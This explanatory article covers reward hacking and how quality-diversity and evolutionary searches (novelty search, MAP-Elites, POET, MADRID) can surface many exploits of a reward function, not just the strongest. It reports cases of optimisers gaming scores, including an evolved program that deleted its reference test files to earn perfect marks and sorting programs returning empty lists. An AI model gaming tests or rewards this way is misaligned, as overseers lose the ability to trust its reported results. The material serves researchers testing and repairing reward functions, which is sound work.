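# Searching for many different exploits of a reward function: quality-diversity and evolutionary methods

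## Why look for many exploits of a reward function and not only the strongest one?

In machine learning, a reward function gives a numerical score to a behaviour or an output, and a program searches for whatever scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and shifts towards those that scored well. In evolutionary computation, where researchers call the reward function a fitness function, the program copies and alters its best candidates over many generations. In both fields, the reward function only approximates the true objective, which is what the designer has in mind.

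*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine behaviour, describes a household robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but whose reward function scores it for keeping visible clutter low. The robot can score well by pushing things under a table or into the wrong cabinet. The loophole, meaning the flaw that lets unwanted behaviour score highly, is that the score covers only what is in sight. Pushing toys under the table is one exploit, meaning a particular behaviour that uses the loophole, and hiding them behind a curtain would be another.

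Researchers usually call this reward hacking, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines formally. A reward function is hackable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another while the true objective ranks them the opposite way. In the paper's example, a robot has three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward function counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If it counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists. The second result depends on the robot having only a few fixed policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a reversal always exists unless the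 reward function ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or one of the two is constant.

Under the definition, a single reversal is enough to show that someone can game a reward function. It doesn't show how many different ways there are to do so, which is what a tester needs to find out.

### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment

Some loopholes are in the reward function itself, and others are in the environment where the agent acts. Dharna and colleagues report one of each from the same benchmark, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, so the agents repeatedly let them recover and shot them down again without finishing off the enemy. Every move was legal, so this loophole was in the reward function, which rewarded the wrong behavior.

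In the other case, the agents left the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. Here the score was reasonable, but the environment had a flaw.

A designer fixes a reward flaw by changing what earns points, and an environment flaw by removing the bug or enforcing a rule that everyone had left unstated. The distinction is fuzzy. The StarCraft designers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer step in. If they had instead deducted points for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour as a reward flaw. Some researchers also separate reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the sensor or memory that produces its score, from reward gaming, in which it leaves that machinery alone, but Skalse and colleagues find this distinction just as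 loose. A reward function could in principle penalise tampering too, provided the effects of tampering show up in what it measures. Both reward flaws and environment flaws produce a high score, and a test that inspects only the scoring rule will miss the flaws in the environment.

### Why an optimiser keeps returning the same exploit

An ordinary optimiser maximises a single score, and finding a second way to reach a high score does not increase it. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) observes that an attack with a single objective tends to return many variants of one strategy.

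Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reason in a stripped-down setting. A program picks one of several outcomes, with probability p for each, and adjusts those probabilities so as to raise its average score. Let a be an outcome's advantage, its score minus the current average. For any two outcomes i and j,

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

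The probability p multiplies the advantage because the program learns more about what it does more often. An outcome that starts slightly ahead therefore gets a larger push, which makes it more frequent, which makes the next push larger still. Two outcomes with equal scores do not stay level unless they start exactly level. (The loop does need something worse to feed on: if every outcome scores the same, all advantages are zero and nothing moves.)

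Language models show the same narrowing. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built tasks with many correct answers, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbours match, and a checker that identifies which answer the model gave. Before reinforcement learning, the small model Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 held-out programming problems in more than one way. After one version of the training, the figure fell to as few as 22. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, asked eight times for each of 128 graph colourings, was always right but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Asking 512 times did not recover the rest. On the programming tasks, which have several hundred correct answers on average, about five hundred attempts found fewer than two percent of them. These were correct answers and not exploits, but a training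 program that receives only a score cannot distinguish them, so exploits should narrow in the same way.

Starting again with a new random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, is an obvious way to look for more exploits that sometimes achieves very little. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), 20 restarts of an agent in an ice-hockey video game produced only two scoring patterns.

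Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, use the stag hunt to calculate how rarely standard training can find the best-paying solution. Two players each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag they get 4 each, and if both choose hare they get 1 each. When they differ, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter takes a heavy loss. With that loss set at 100, their theorem puts the chance that standard training from a random start ends with both hunting stag at under 2 percent. An experimenter would need about fifty restarts, on average, to see it once. Restarts usually miss this solution, although it pays the most, because very few starting points lead to it, and a new seed doesn't change that proportion. If the experimenter instead alters the payoffs at random, trains on the altered game and then tries the result in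 the original one, the theorem gives a better than 99 percent chance of success after ten attempts.

Restarts sometimes find different solutions. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, a 2020 study of treatment policies for sepsis patients, found that new seeds produced qualitatively different policies with similar estimated value. Restarting works well when many solutions have similar scores and each is easy to reach from some starting point, but a tester rarely knows beforehand whether these conditions hold.

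### A constructed example with three exploits

This example and its numbers are invented. A robot has ten minutes to tidy ten items off the floor. A camera counts the items it can see, and the robot scores one point for each item that disappears from view. The intended behaviour, putting items away properly, is slow and scores 6. Turning the camera to the wall scores 10. Pushing the items under the sofa scores 9, because one is too tall to fit. Stuffing them into the nearest cupboard scores 7.

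Suppose that the designer trains the robot, looks at the result, patches what is wrong and trains again.

In round one the robot turns the camera, and the designer bolts the camera down. In round two it pushes items under the sofa, and the designer adds a sensor there. In round three it crams everything into a cupboard, and the designer changes the score so that an item counts only in its proper place. The designer then needs a fourth training run to check that the robot tidies up. If the designer had stopped after round two, the robot would cram everything into the cupboard, because that scores 7 and tidying up scores 6.

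This account assumes that each run finds the highest score available, which a real optimiser may not do. Suppose that the untrained robot uses the sofa in 60 percent of its attempts, the cupboard in 20, proper storage in 15 and the camera in 5. The average score is 8.2. By the formula above, the sofa's push is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the camera's is 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09, so use of the sofa grows faster at first, although the camera scores higher. With exact calculation and unlimited time, the camera would catch up. But a real program learns from a limited number of sampled attempts, and as d'Aliberti and colleagues point out, a solution that becomes rare drops out of the samples and contributes almost nothing to the update. The designer might therefore patch the sofa exploit first, or see the camera exploit only much later.

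Quality-diversity search, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites, looks for a collection of solutions that score well and differ from one another in chosen respects. (Its forerunner, novelty search, rewards new behaviour alone and ignores the score.) Here the designer could tell the search to sort attempts by how the items left the camera's view and to keep the best attempt of each type. If the search reaches all four types, a single run returns this:

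| How the items left view | Best attempt kept | Score | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | Turns the camera to the wall | 10 | The robot can reach the camera |
| Under furniture | Pushes items under the sofa | 9 | The camera cannot see there |
| In the wrong container | Fills the nearest cupboard | 7 | The score ignores where items go |
| In the proper place | Tidies up | 6 | None |

The designer sees every problem at once and may notice that the last repair, scoring items by whether they are in their proper place, would have fixed both the sofa and the cupboard problems. The run has to spread its attempts over four types, so it may use as much computing time as several ordinary runs. The table also depends on the choice to sort by how the items left view. If the designer had sorted by the robot's speed, the sofa and the cupboard might have landed in the same group, and the search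 would have discarded the cupboard.

### What the cheaper methods do well

Hand-written tests are the alternative that takes the least effort. A tester lists known tricks, tries each and records the score. Shihab and Afrin note that such a suite covers only the failures its author anticipated. But hand-written tests are better than a search for checking whether a patch worked. Fuchs and colleagues warn that if an exploit fails to turn up in a second search after a patch, this does not prove that the patch worked, because the search may have explored elsewhere. Checking the patch requires replaying the old exploit, which a hand-written test does.

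Random restarts don't require deciding what counts as different, and they can all run at the same time. Changes that take little effort can also widen the range of results. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different language models converge on different answers, so pooling two models' responses covered more solutions than either model gave alone. Making a model's choices more random also helped, though it sometimes reduced accuracy.

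An advantage of patch-and-retrain is that it tests the repaired system. A patch can open a new loophole, which a list of exploits made before the patch cannot include. This happened with the hide-and-seek agents that Dharna and colleagues describe. The hiders first won by endlessly carrying a wall away from the seekers across a playground without edges. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalised agents for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to surf on top of boxes into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to force ramps out through the new walls. A search of the original playground could not have found the ramp exploit because those walls did not exist yet.

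The rounds run one after another, and each one needs a person. Researchers have therefore automated part of the loop with a program that learns one strategy and then looks for another sufficiently unlike it. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) aimed to find as many distinct solutions as possible, even after reaching the best one, and reported six visibly different winning strategies in six rounds on a hard StarCraft map. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) contrasts this sequential approach with training a whole population together. With either approach, a person is needed only at the end, to judge a batch of candidates.

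### The case against diversity

Much of the effort in a search for many exploits goes to weak ones. If a company will train one system on one reward function, the exploit that matters is the one that training will find, and a tester could reasonably use the whole budget to find that exploit and make it as strong as possible. More solutions are also not inherently better, as d'Aliberti and colleagues point out.

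Shihab and Afrin used a quality-diversity search to collect exploits of a process reward model, a learned model that scores each step of reasoning. They then trained the model further on exploits to repair it. This worked, but they credit the improvement to the further training and not to the diversity of the collection.

How much a weaker exploit matters depends largely on whether it still outscores the intended behaviour. In the tidying example, the cupboard is the weakest exploit but still outscores the intended behaviour, so it becomes the highest-scoring option as soon as the designer closes the other two. An exploit that scored 5 would be far less worrying, at least where training can reach the intended behaviour. A sensible search would therefore set its threshold near the intended behaviour's score and ignore most exploits below it, which answers much of the complaint about wasted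 effort.

The value of finding many exploits also depends on whether they share a cause. Finding the strongest is enough if one repair closes them all, but if each needs its own repair, a tester who knows only the strongest still has most of the work to do. The strongest exploit can also differ between training runs, because which exploit a run finds depends partly on the model's starting probabilities, and a different model may have different ones. The argument for concentrating on one exploit is therefore strongest when the reward function, the model and the training method are all fixed, and it weakens each time a developer reuses the same reward function on something new.

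## How do novelty search, MAP-Elites and open-ended search work?

Novelty search, MAP-Elites and related methods all repeat the same few steps. The program takes an existing solution, mutates a copy of it (changes it at random), runs the result and decides whether to keep it. The methods differ mostly in how the program decides. This matters a great deal to a tester, who never sees the exploits that the program discards.

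### Deception and the novelty score

Novelty search grew out of a problem that evolutionary researchers call deception. A reward function is deceptive if a program that keeps moving towards higher scores never reaches the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull. To get free, you have to push your fingers together first, which looks like a step backwards, so a program that accepts only improvements would keep pulling.

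A reward function is deceptive when the route to its highest score passes through low scores. This is a different fault from a loophole, because the highest-scoring behaviour may be exactly what the designer wants. Deception can also hide exploits. If a robot has to do badly for a while before it discovers how to turn a camera round, an ordinary optimiser may never find that exploit.

Novelty search drops the score altogether and rewards a candidate for behaving unlike earlier ones. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, such as the place where a robot ends up, and a way to measure the distance between two descriptors. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

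ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. Suppose that k is 3. If the three nearest robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the novelty is 2. A robot that stops in an empty corner, with its nearest neighbours 6, 7 and 8 metres away, gets 7 and is more likely to have offspring.

Novelty search scores a candidate's novelty by comparing it with its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of past candidates. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold when it is evaluated. Without the archive, a population could leave a region and later get high novelty scores for returning to it.

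Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can avoid trying everything because there are far fewer behaviours than programs. A huge number of different neural networks will drive a robot into the same corner, and once a few have done so, ending up there gets a very low novelty score. A two-legged robot would first find several ways to fall over, and would then have to stay upright for a moment to do anything new.

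### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, with sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. They evolved the neural network that steers the robot using NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections. They ran three versions of NEAT that differed only in the reward. One rewarded the robot for finishing close to the goal. Another rewarded novelty, with the robot's final position as the descriptor. The third, a control, assigned scores at random.

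The experiment used two mazes. The medium maze had dead ends that led close to the goal. The hard maze was more deceptive because the robot had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal. Each version was run 40 times on each maze.

| Reward | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
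| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the 3 as a 4.) On the medium maze, novelty search tried about 18,000 robots on average before it succeeded, and the version that rewarded closeness to the goal tried about 56,000. On the hard maze, doing so was no better than rewarding robots at random.

In the same paper, Lehman and Stanley also found conditions in which novelty search fails. When they removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that the robot could drive off into open space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2, which isn't a significant difference. A robot could now be novel by stopping somewhere new outside the maze, without learning anything about corridors.

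They also varied the descriptor. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run produced a descriptor of 400 numbers and barely affected performance. Dividing the maze into a 4×4 grid, so that the program could distinguish only 16 final positions, made the search about three times slower, but it still solved the maze. When the descriptor was closeness to the goal, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because two robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical even if they were on opposite sides of it. A search for exploits would have the same problem if it used score as the descriptor, since two exploits can earn similar scores in completely different ways.

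If a reward function had several exploits, novelty search would tend to find those with different descriptors, including weak ones that an ordinary optimiser would abandon. But it doesn't select for high scores. The archive is used to measure novelty, so it might keep the first robot that nudges the camera and leave out a later one that turns the camera all the way round, if their descriptors are similar. A tester would have to log every candidate and check the scores afterwards.

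### Competing only with neighbours

Novelty alone also does badly when the descriptor has little to do with the task. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved simulated creatures and described each one by its height, mass and number of moving joints. Rewarding only new body shapes typically produced a wide variety of creatures that couldn't travel. Adding distance travelled as a second goal led most runs back to a single body plan, because some shapes are better suited to moving.

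Novelty search with local competition lets each creature compete only with similar ones. The program finds a creature's 15 nearest neighbours by body shape and counts how many of them it outperforms. A tall, thin creature that beats 12 of its neighbours gets a local score of 12, even if every squat creature in the population travels further. The program treats this local score and novelty as separate goals. It ranks one creature above another only if the first is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

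Lehman and Stanley ran each setup 15 times. Novelty combined with ordinary competition produced the creature that travelled furthest. Local competition produced the best creatures across the whole range of body types, often with worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures in the same final population. Because the population has a fixed size, keeping weaker body types leaves fewer places for improving the strongest. The best creatures under local competition were still not significantly worse than those from a search that rewarded distance without novelty.

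A weak exploit could therefore survive alongside a strong one if their descriptors were far enough apart. It would have no guaranteed place in the population, though, because a region becomes less novel as it fills up. The population may then drift elsewhere and lose an exploit it held earlier.

### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune (2015) argue in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that these shifting pressures make local competition hard to predict. A sparse region attracts the search, becomes crowded, and attracts it again once other regions have filled. Their alternative, MAP-Elites, uses a fixed grid. Each descriptor forms one axis, which the designer divides into intervals. Each cell holds an elite, the best solution found so far whose descriptors fall within that cell.

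The program fills the grid with a batch of random solutions, keeping the best one in each cell, and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a filled cell at random, with equal probability for each.
2. Copy its elite and mutate the copy. (Some versions also combine parts of two elites.)
3. Run the copy, and record its score and its descriptor.
4. Look up the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the copy there. If the copy beats the elite in that cell, replace the elite. Otherwise discard the copy.

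The program can't aim directly for an empty cell because it changes the weights of a network, or some other set of instructions, and has to run the result to find out which cell the behaviour belongs in. The grid also doesn't show whether a cell is empty because nothing could fill it, as when physics rules out a robot of a certain height and weight, or because the search missed a solution that exists.

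In step 4 the copy competes with the elite of its new cell, not with its parent, so progress in one part of the grid can help another. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some elites, they found that parents mostly came from nearby cells, but lineages often passed through many regions of the grid. They also cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted one cell. This affects how much effort it takes to look for many exploits, because an attempt at one kind of behaviour can be a useful starting point for another.

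Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns. It beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition and random sampling on all four of their measures, including the single best score, which is the only thing the ordinary algorithm tries to improve. They suggest that the ordinary algorithm fell behind because the task was deceptive. Random sampling filled more of the grid than novelty search with local competition did, even though the latter is designed to produce diversity. Mouret and Clune called the data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

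### Seven updates on a 3×3 grid

The tidying robot described earlier earns a point for each of ten items that leaves the camera's view. The numbers in this example are invented. The designer sorts behaviours by how far the robot drives (short, medium or long) and by how many items it lifts off the floor (0–3, 4–7 or 8–10). The search begins with two random solutions. In the first, the robot stays still and scores 0. In the second, it wanders a medium distance and accidentally knocks 2 items behind a curtain.

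| Update | Elite chosen | What the mutated copy does | Its cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays put (0) | Knocks the camera slightly askew | Short, 0–3 | 4 | Replaces the 0 |
| 2 | Blunders about (2) | Pushes items behind the curtain | Medium, 0–3 | 8 | Replaces the 2 |
| 3 | Curtain (8) | Lifts items into the nearest cupboard | Medium, 4–7 | 5 | Fills an empty cell |
| 4 | Cupboard (5) | Carries items to their proper places | Long, 4–7 | 4 | Fills an empty cell |
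| 5 | Curtain (8) | Pushes items under the sofa | Medium, 0–3 | 9 | Replaces the curtain |
| 6 | Cupboard (5) | Fills the cupboard but drops some items | Medium, 4–7 | 3 | Discarded |
| 7 | Camera askew (4) | Turns the camera to the wall | Short, 0–3 | 10 | Replaces the 4 |

After seven updates the archive looks like this:

| Items lifted | Short drive | Medium drive | Long drive |
|---|---|---|---|
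| 8–10 | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| 4–7 | Empty | Cupboard, 5 | Proper places, 4 |
| 0–3 | Camera, 10 | Sofa, 9 | Empty |

In update 3, the cupboard robot scored 5, when the archive already held a robot that scored 8. A program that kept only the best solution would have discarded the cupboard robot, and its descendant, which tidied properly, would not have appeared in update 4.

In update 5, MAP-Elites lost a working exploit. Hiding items behind the curtain scored 8, while this robot can earn at most 6 by tidying properly. But the curtain and sofa exploits both involve a medium drive and no lifting, so they fall in the same cell, and the archive kept only the sofa exploit, which scored higher. If the designer now blocks the space under the sofa, the curtain exploit will still work, but the archive will have no record of it. MAP-Elites keeps at most one exploit per cell, however many the search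 finds, and it keeps none if a legitimate solution in that cell scores higher.

One remedy is to store more than one solution in each cell. *Quality Diversity* (2016), which compares these algorithms on robot mazes, includes a version of MAP-Elites with a second slot in each cell, where a lower-scoring newcomer has a 30 percent chance of being stored. The second slot is meant to help the search get through low-scoring regions. It could also preserve a second exploit, but only by chance, so a tester who wants a complete list of exploits should log the discarded candidates.

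### Coverage and QD score

Coverage is the fraction of cells that meet some condition. If the condition is that a cell holds anything, the example's coverage is 4 out of 9, or 44 percent. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, divide by all the cells in the grid, while Mouret and Clune divide by only the cells that something could fill. If the items lie so far apart that no robot could lift eight of them on a short drive, the cell for that combination doesn't count, and the example's coverage is at least 4 out of 8. Mouret and Clune's definition is hard to apply because nobody usually knows which cells are impossible to fill.

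A tester can also set a stricter condition, such as a score above 6, the most that proper tidying can reach. Only 2 of the 9 cells, the camera and the sofa, pass. The cupboard can eventually reach 7 but hasn't yet, so the number of cells that pass depends on how long the search has run as well as on the reward function.

The QD score, short for quality-diversity score, adds up the scores of all the elites:

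QD score = Σ f(elite in cell c), summed over all filled cells c,

where f is the reward function. In the example this is 10 + 9 + 5 + 4 = 28. *Quality Diversity* uses it to give credit both for filling a new cell and for improving an old one. It is less well suited to counting exploits. Update 5 raised the QD score from 21 to 22 by removing the curtain exploit from the archive. (The sum also assumes that scores are never negative, since otherwise filling a new cell could lower the total.)

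A search with lower coverage can have a higher QD score. Donaghy and Rastogi evolved small programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer memory. Language models wrote the mutations. A single model filled 63 percent of the grid and reached a QD score of 20.46. Four copies of one model, which made the same total number of calls and could share their best programs, filled only 59 percent but reached 29.85. The four copies found fewer kinds of program, but their programs scored higher. A tester who wants as many different exploits as possible might therefore prefer the single model.

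### How the number of cells grows

A designer who worries about losing exploits can add more descriptors, but the number of cells grows quickly, because m intervals on each of d axes make mᵈ cells. With three intervals per axis, two axes make 9 cells and ten make 59,049. One descriptor in *Quality Diversity* records which of four compass directions a robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run, and this alone makes 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. With ten intervals per axis, six axes make a million cells. A search that tries a million candidates then averages one per cell, so most of the cells it fills keep the first solution they receive without ever comparing it with another.

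A later version, CVT-MAP-Elites, avoids this by letting the designer fix the number of cells in advance, however many descriptors there are. It divides the space of descriptors into that many regions of similar size. This keeps the search manageable, but with more descriptors each region covers a wider range of behaviour, so more exploits fall into the same one.

The type of descriptor matters as well as the number. *Quality Diversity* calls a descriptor aligned if finding new values of it tends to lead to higher scores. A robot's final position in a maze is aligned, since a robot that keeps finishing in new places will eventually finish at the exit. The search could fill all 1,024 compass-direction cells without any robot reaching the exit, so that descriptor is unaligned. Designers often want unaligned descriptors anyway, because the differences that interest them, such as body shape, have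 little to do with success. The paper proposes using two descriptors at once. In its MAP-Elites version, the program keeps a separate grid for each descriptor, draws parents from both and tries every new solution in both. This overcame some of the difficulties in the paper's mazes. A tester could do the same, with one grid that sorts exploits in a way people find meaningful and another that helps the search reach high scores.

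### Replacing blind mutation and hand-picked descriptors

Random mutation works poorly on large neural networks because a random change to thousands of weights seldom improves anything. PGA-MAP-Elites keeps the MAP-Elites loop but produces only half of its new solutions by mutation. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how it produces the other half. The program stores the actions and rewards from earlier runs and uses them to train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow an action. It then takes an elite from the archive and changes its weights in small steps towards actions for which the critic predicts more reward. All the new solutions go through the usual test for a place in a cell.

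The critic speeds up progress but tends to push all the robots towards the same behaviour. If it has learned that turning the camera earns the most reward, its predictions may steer a sofa-pushing robot towards the camera. The new robot then belongs in the camera's cell, where it will probably score lower than the existing elite and be discarded. The sofa exploit stays in the archive, but half of the search effort does little to improve it.

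Faldor and colleagues avoid this by giving the critic the descriptor as an extra input, so it predicts the reward for a robot that behaves in a specified way. The small steps can then make a sofa-pusher better at pushing. Their newest version, DCRL-MAP-Elites, also trains a single network to produce whatever behaviour the program specifies, and enters the results as candidates. On seven simulated locomotion tasks, it matched or beat five other quality-diversity algorithms on both coverage and QD score.

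Batra, Tjanaka and colleagues introduced Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence (PPGA) in 2023. It uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to estimate how to change the weights of one current network to raise the score and, separately, to raise each descriptor. It then mixes these changes in random proportions. For the tidying robot, one mixture might lead to a higher score and a longer drive, and another to fewer lifted items even if the score falls.

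Each mixture produces a new network that competes for a cell. PPGA checks which mixtures improved the archive most and makes similar ones more likely in the next round. It also moves the current network in the direction that worked best, then branches out again from there. PPGA can therefore steer its search towards unexplored cells, while plain MAP-Elites relies on random mutations to reach them. The method needs descriptors that can be broken down into measurements at each moment, such as whether a foot is touching the ground, which suits the simulated walking robots in its experiments. Its archive still holds one elite per cell, so it would lose the curtain exploit just as MAP-Elites does.

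Some versions learn the descriptor from data. AURORA, which Antoine Cully introduced in 2019, records a robot's sensor readings and trains a network to compress each recording into a few numbers and reconstruct the recording from them. Those numbers serve as the descriptor. As new behaviour turns up, the program retrains the network and sorts the archive again. A learned descriptor could separate two exploits that no designer had thought to separate, perhaps the curtain and the sofa. It could also waste cells on differences that don't matter, such as the lighting in the room, and a person may have trouble working out what a learned axis measures. A search can also exploit flaws in its descriptor, whether a person chose it or a network learned it.

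### When the tasks and opponents change too

In all of these methods, the task stays the same while the solutions change. Open-ended search also changes the tasks or the opponents, so there's no fixed grid to finish filling. The best-known example is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019. Its solutions are neural networks that control a two-legged walker, and its tasks are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground.

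POET keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of one course and one walker, and starts with a single easy course. It then repeats these steps, some of them only every so often:

1. Train each walker on its own course.
2. Mutate the courses whose walkers do well enough, to create new courses.
3. Reject any new course that is too easy or too hard for the walkers available, and give preference to those that differ most from earlier courses. (POET measures the difference by distance to nearest neighbours, as in novelty search.)
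4. Try walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, replace the resident with a copy of the visitor.
5. When the list is full, retire the oldest pairs.

Step 4 lets a walker escape a poor habit that its own course never penalized. In one of the original experiments, a walker on flat ground had settled into moving without fully standing up. A copy went to a course with small stumps, where it learned to stand. A descendant of that copy then returned to the flat course and replaced the crouching walker.

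That is good for training but less good for keeping a record of exploits. If the crouching walk had been an exploit, POET would have deleted it. Each course has room for only one walker, so two exploits of the same course can't both survive, and step 4 could spread an exploit that works on every course through the whole list. Step 3 may also hide flaws, because POET rejects a new course as too easy if a loophole immediately gives an existing walker a near-perfect score. However, POET can reach flaws that, like the ramp trick in hide-and-seek, don't exist in the original environment.

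Changing opponents has a similar effect. In Donaghy and Rastogi's Core War experiments, each new program fights a pool that includes the winners of recent rounds. A program whose trick worked in round two may fail in round ten, and a better program can then take its cell. Scores from different rounds are therefore not directly comparable. Donaghy and Rastogi also test their winners against a fixed set of human-written programs, which gives them a consistent measure across rounds.

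MAESTRO, a system described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), varies the opponent and the environment together. For each opponent, it stores environments in which the learning agent has high regret, meaning the agent scores much lower than it could have. The combination with the highest regret may not include the opponent or the environment that is hardest on average. A tester who varied opponents in one standard environment, then environments against one standard opponent, could miss that combination.

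Samvelyan's other system, MADRID, keeps the agent fixed and uses a MAP-Elites-style archive to collect situations in which it fails. He applied it to TiZero, an agent trained to play a football video game. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and has a further axis for the reference player with which TiZero is compared. The program mutates a stored situation, estimates the regret (how much better the reference player would have done than TiZero), and keeps the new situation if its regret is higher than that of the one already in its cell. MADRID's archive therefore holds failures, whereas an ordinary MAP-Elites archive mixes exploits with legitimate solutions. But it keeps only one situation per cell, so if TiZero makes two different mistakes with the ball in the same place and the same reference player, only the one with higher regret remains.

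## Which loopholes has artificial evolution found?

Most of the well-known stories about artificial evolution gaming a reward function appear in two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Its sequel, by Dharna and colleagues, adds 26 from across machine learning, a few of which involve evolution.

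Most of the exploits in the first collection came from searches that selected for score alone. They are good evidence that loopholes turn up in many kinds of experiment, but they aren't evidence that searching for diversity finds more. A handful came from quality-diversity searches that produced behaviour the designers had thought impossible.

### Exploits from searches for a high score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved them. He hoped for limbs or snake-like crawling, but scored each creature only by its average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. According to Lehman and colleagues, he instead got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, turning the energy stored in their height into speed. Some somersaulted to keep moving for longer. The scoring rule counted speed that came from the starting position,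 so Sims fixed it by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

Peter Krcah later built on this work and selected for jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that never moved and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. They were long poles with a few large blocks at the top, and they kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung up into the air.

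Krcah's repair didn't fix the underlying problem, because creatures could still gain from being tall. Lehman and colleagues don't report a second repair. Krcah also selected for score alone. The repair created the new exploit, as with the ramp trick in hide-and-seek, so a diverse archive built under the first score couldn't have included it. But that archive might have contained tall bodies of many shapes, which could have prompted him to limit height.

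In a different kind of case, researchers were using evolution to repair faulty software. They scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which they kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran. The scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare against, so the other candidates got full marks too.

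This is a problem for anyone who plans to fill an archive with exploits, because one program's use of the loophole gave its neighbours perfect scores even though they did nothing unusual. An archive built during that run could have held dozens of high-scoring elites, only one of which used the loophole. To tell them apart, a tester would have to run each elite again in a fresh copy of the environment.

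The same line of work produced other exploits under other scoring rules. When the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. When the score limited processor use, evolution produced programs that slept forever. The researchers dealt with all of these by changing the scoring or forbidding certain actions. They selected for test scores throughout, and each exploit came from a different scoring rule, so these examples don't show how many exploits any one rule had.

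The Atari game Q\*bert is more useful for that purpose. A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to evolve neural networks that play it, selecting only for the game's own score. The search found two bugs. In one, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and gets the points for the kill without losing a life, so it can repeat the trick until time runs out. In the other, the player completes the first level in a particular sequence, after which the platforms blink and the player keeps gaining points without the next level ever starting. This second bug raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, and developers of a different version of the game hadn't known about it. A search for score alone can therefore find more than one exploit of the same game. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many runs this took, and they mention no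 fix.

### The oscillator that became a radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an exploit that depended on the room as well as the scoring. In this 2002 experiment, they evolved a real electronic circuit on a board of programmable switches, which connected transistors and other parts in whatever pattern the search produced. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a regular wave, running at 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which normally set the timing, to see whether evolution would find some other physical property to use.

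The score had separate parts for producing any measurable signal, matching the target frequency and holding it steady. The first part was meant to help the search get started, since a random circuit is unlikely to oscillate. The measurement lasted 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

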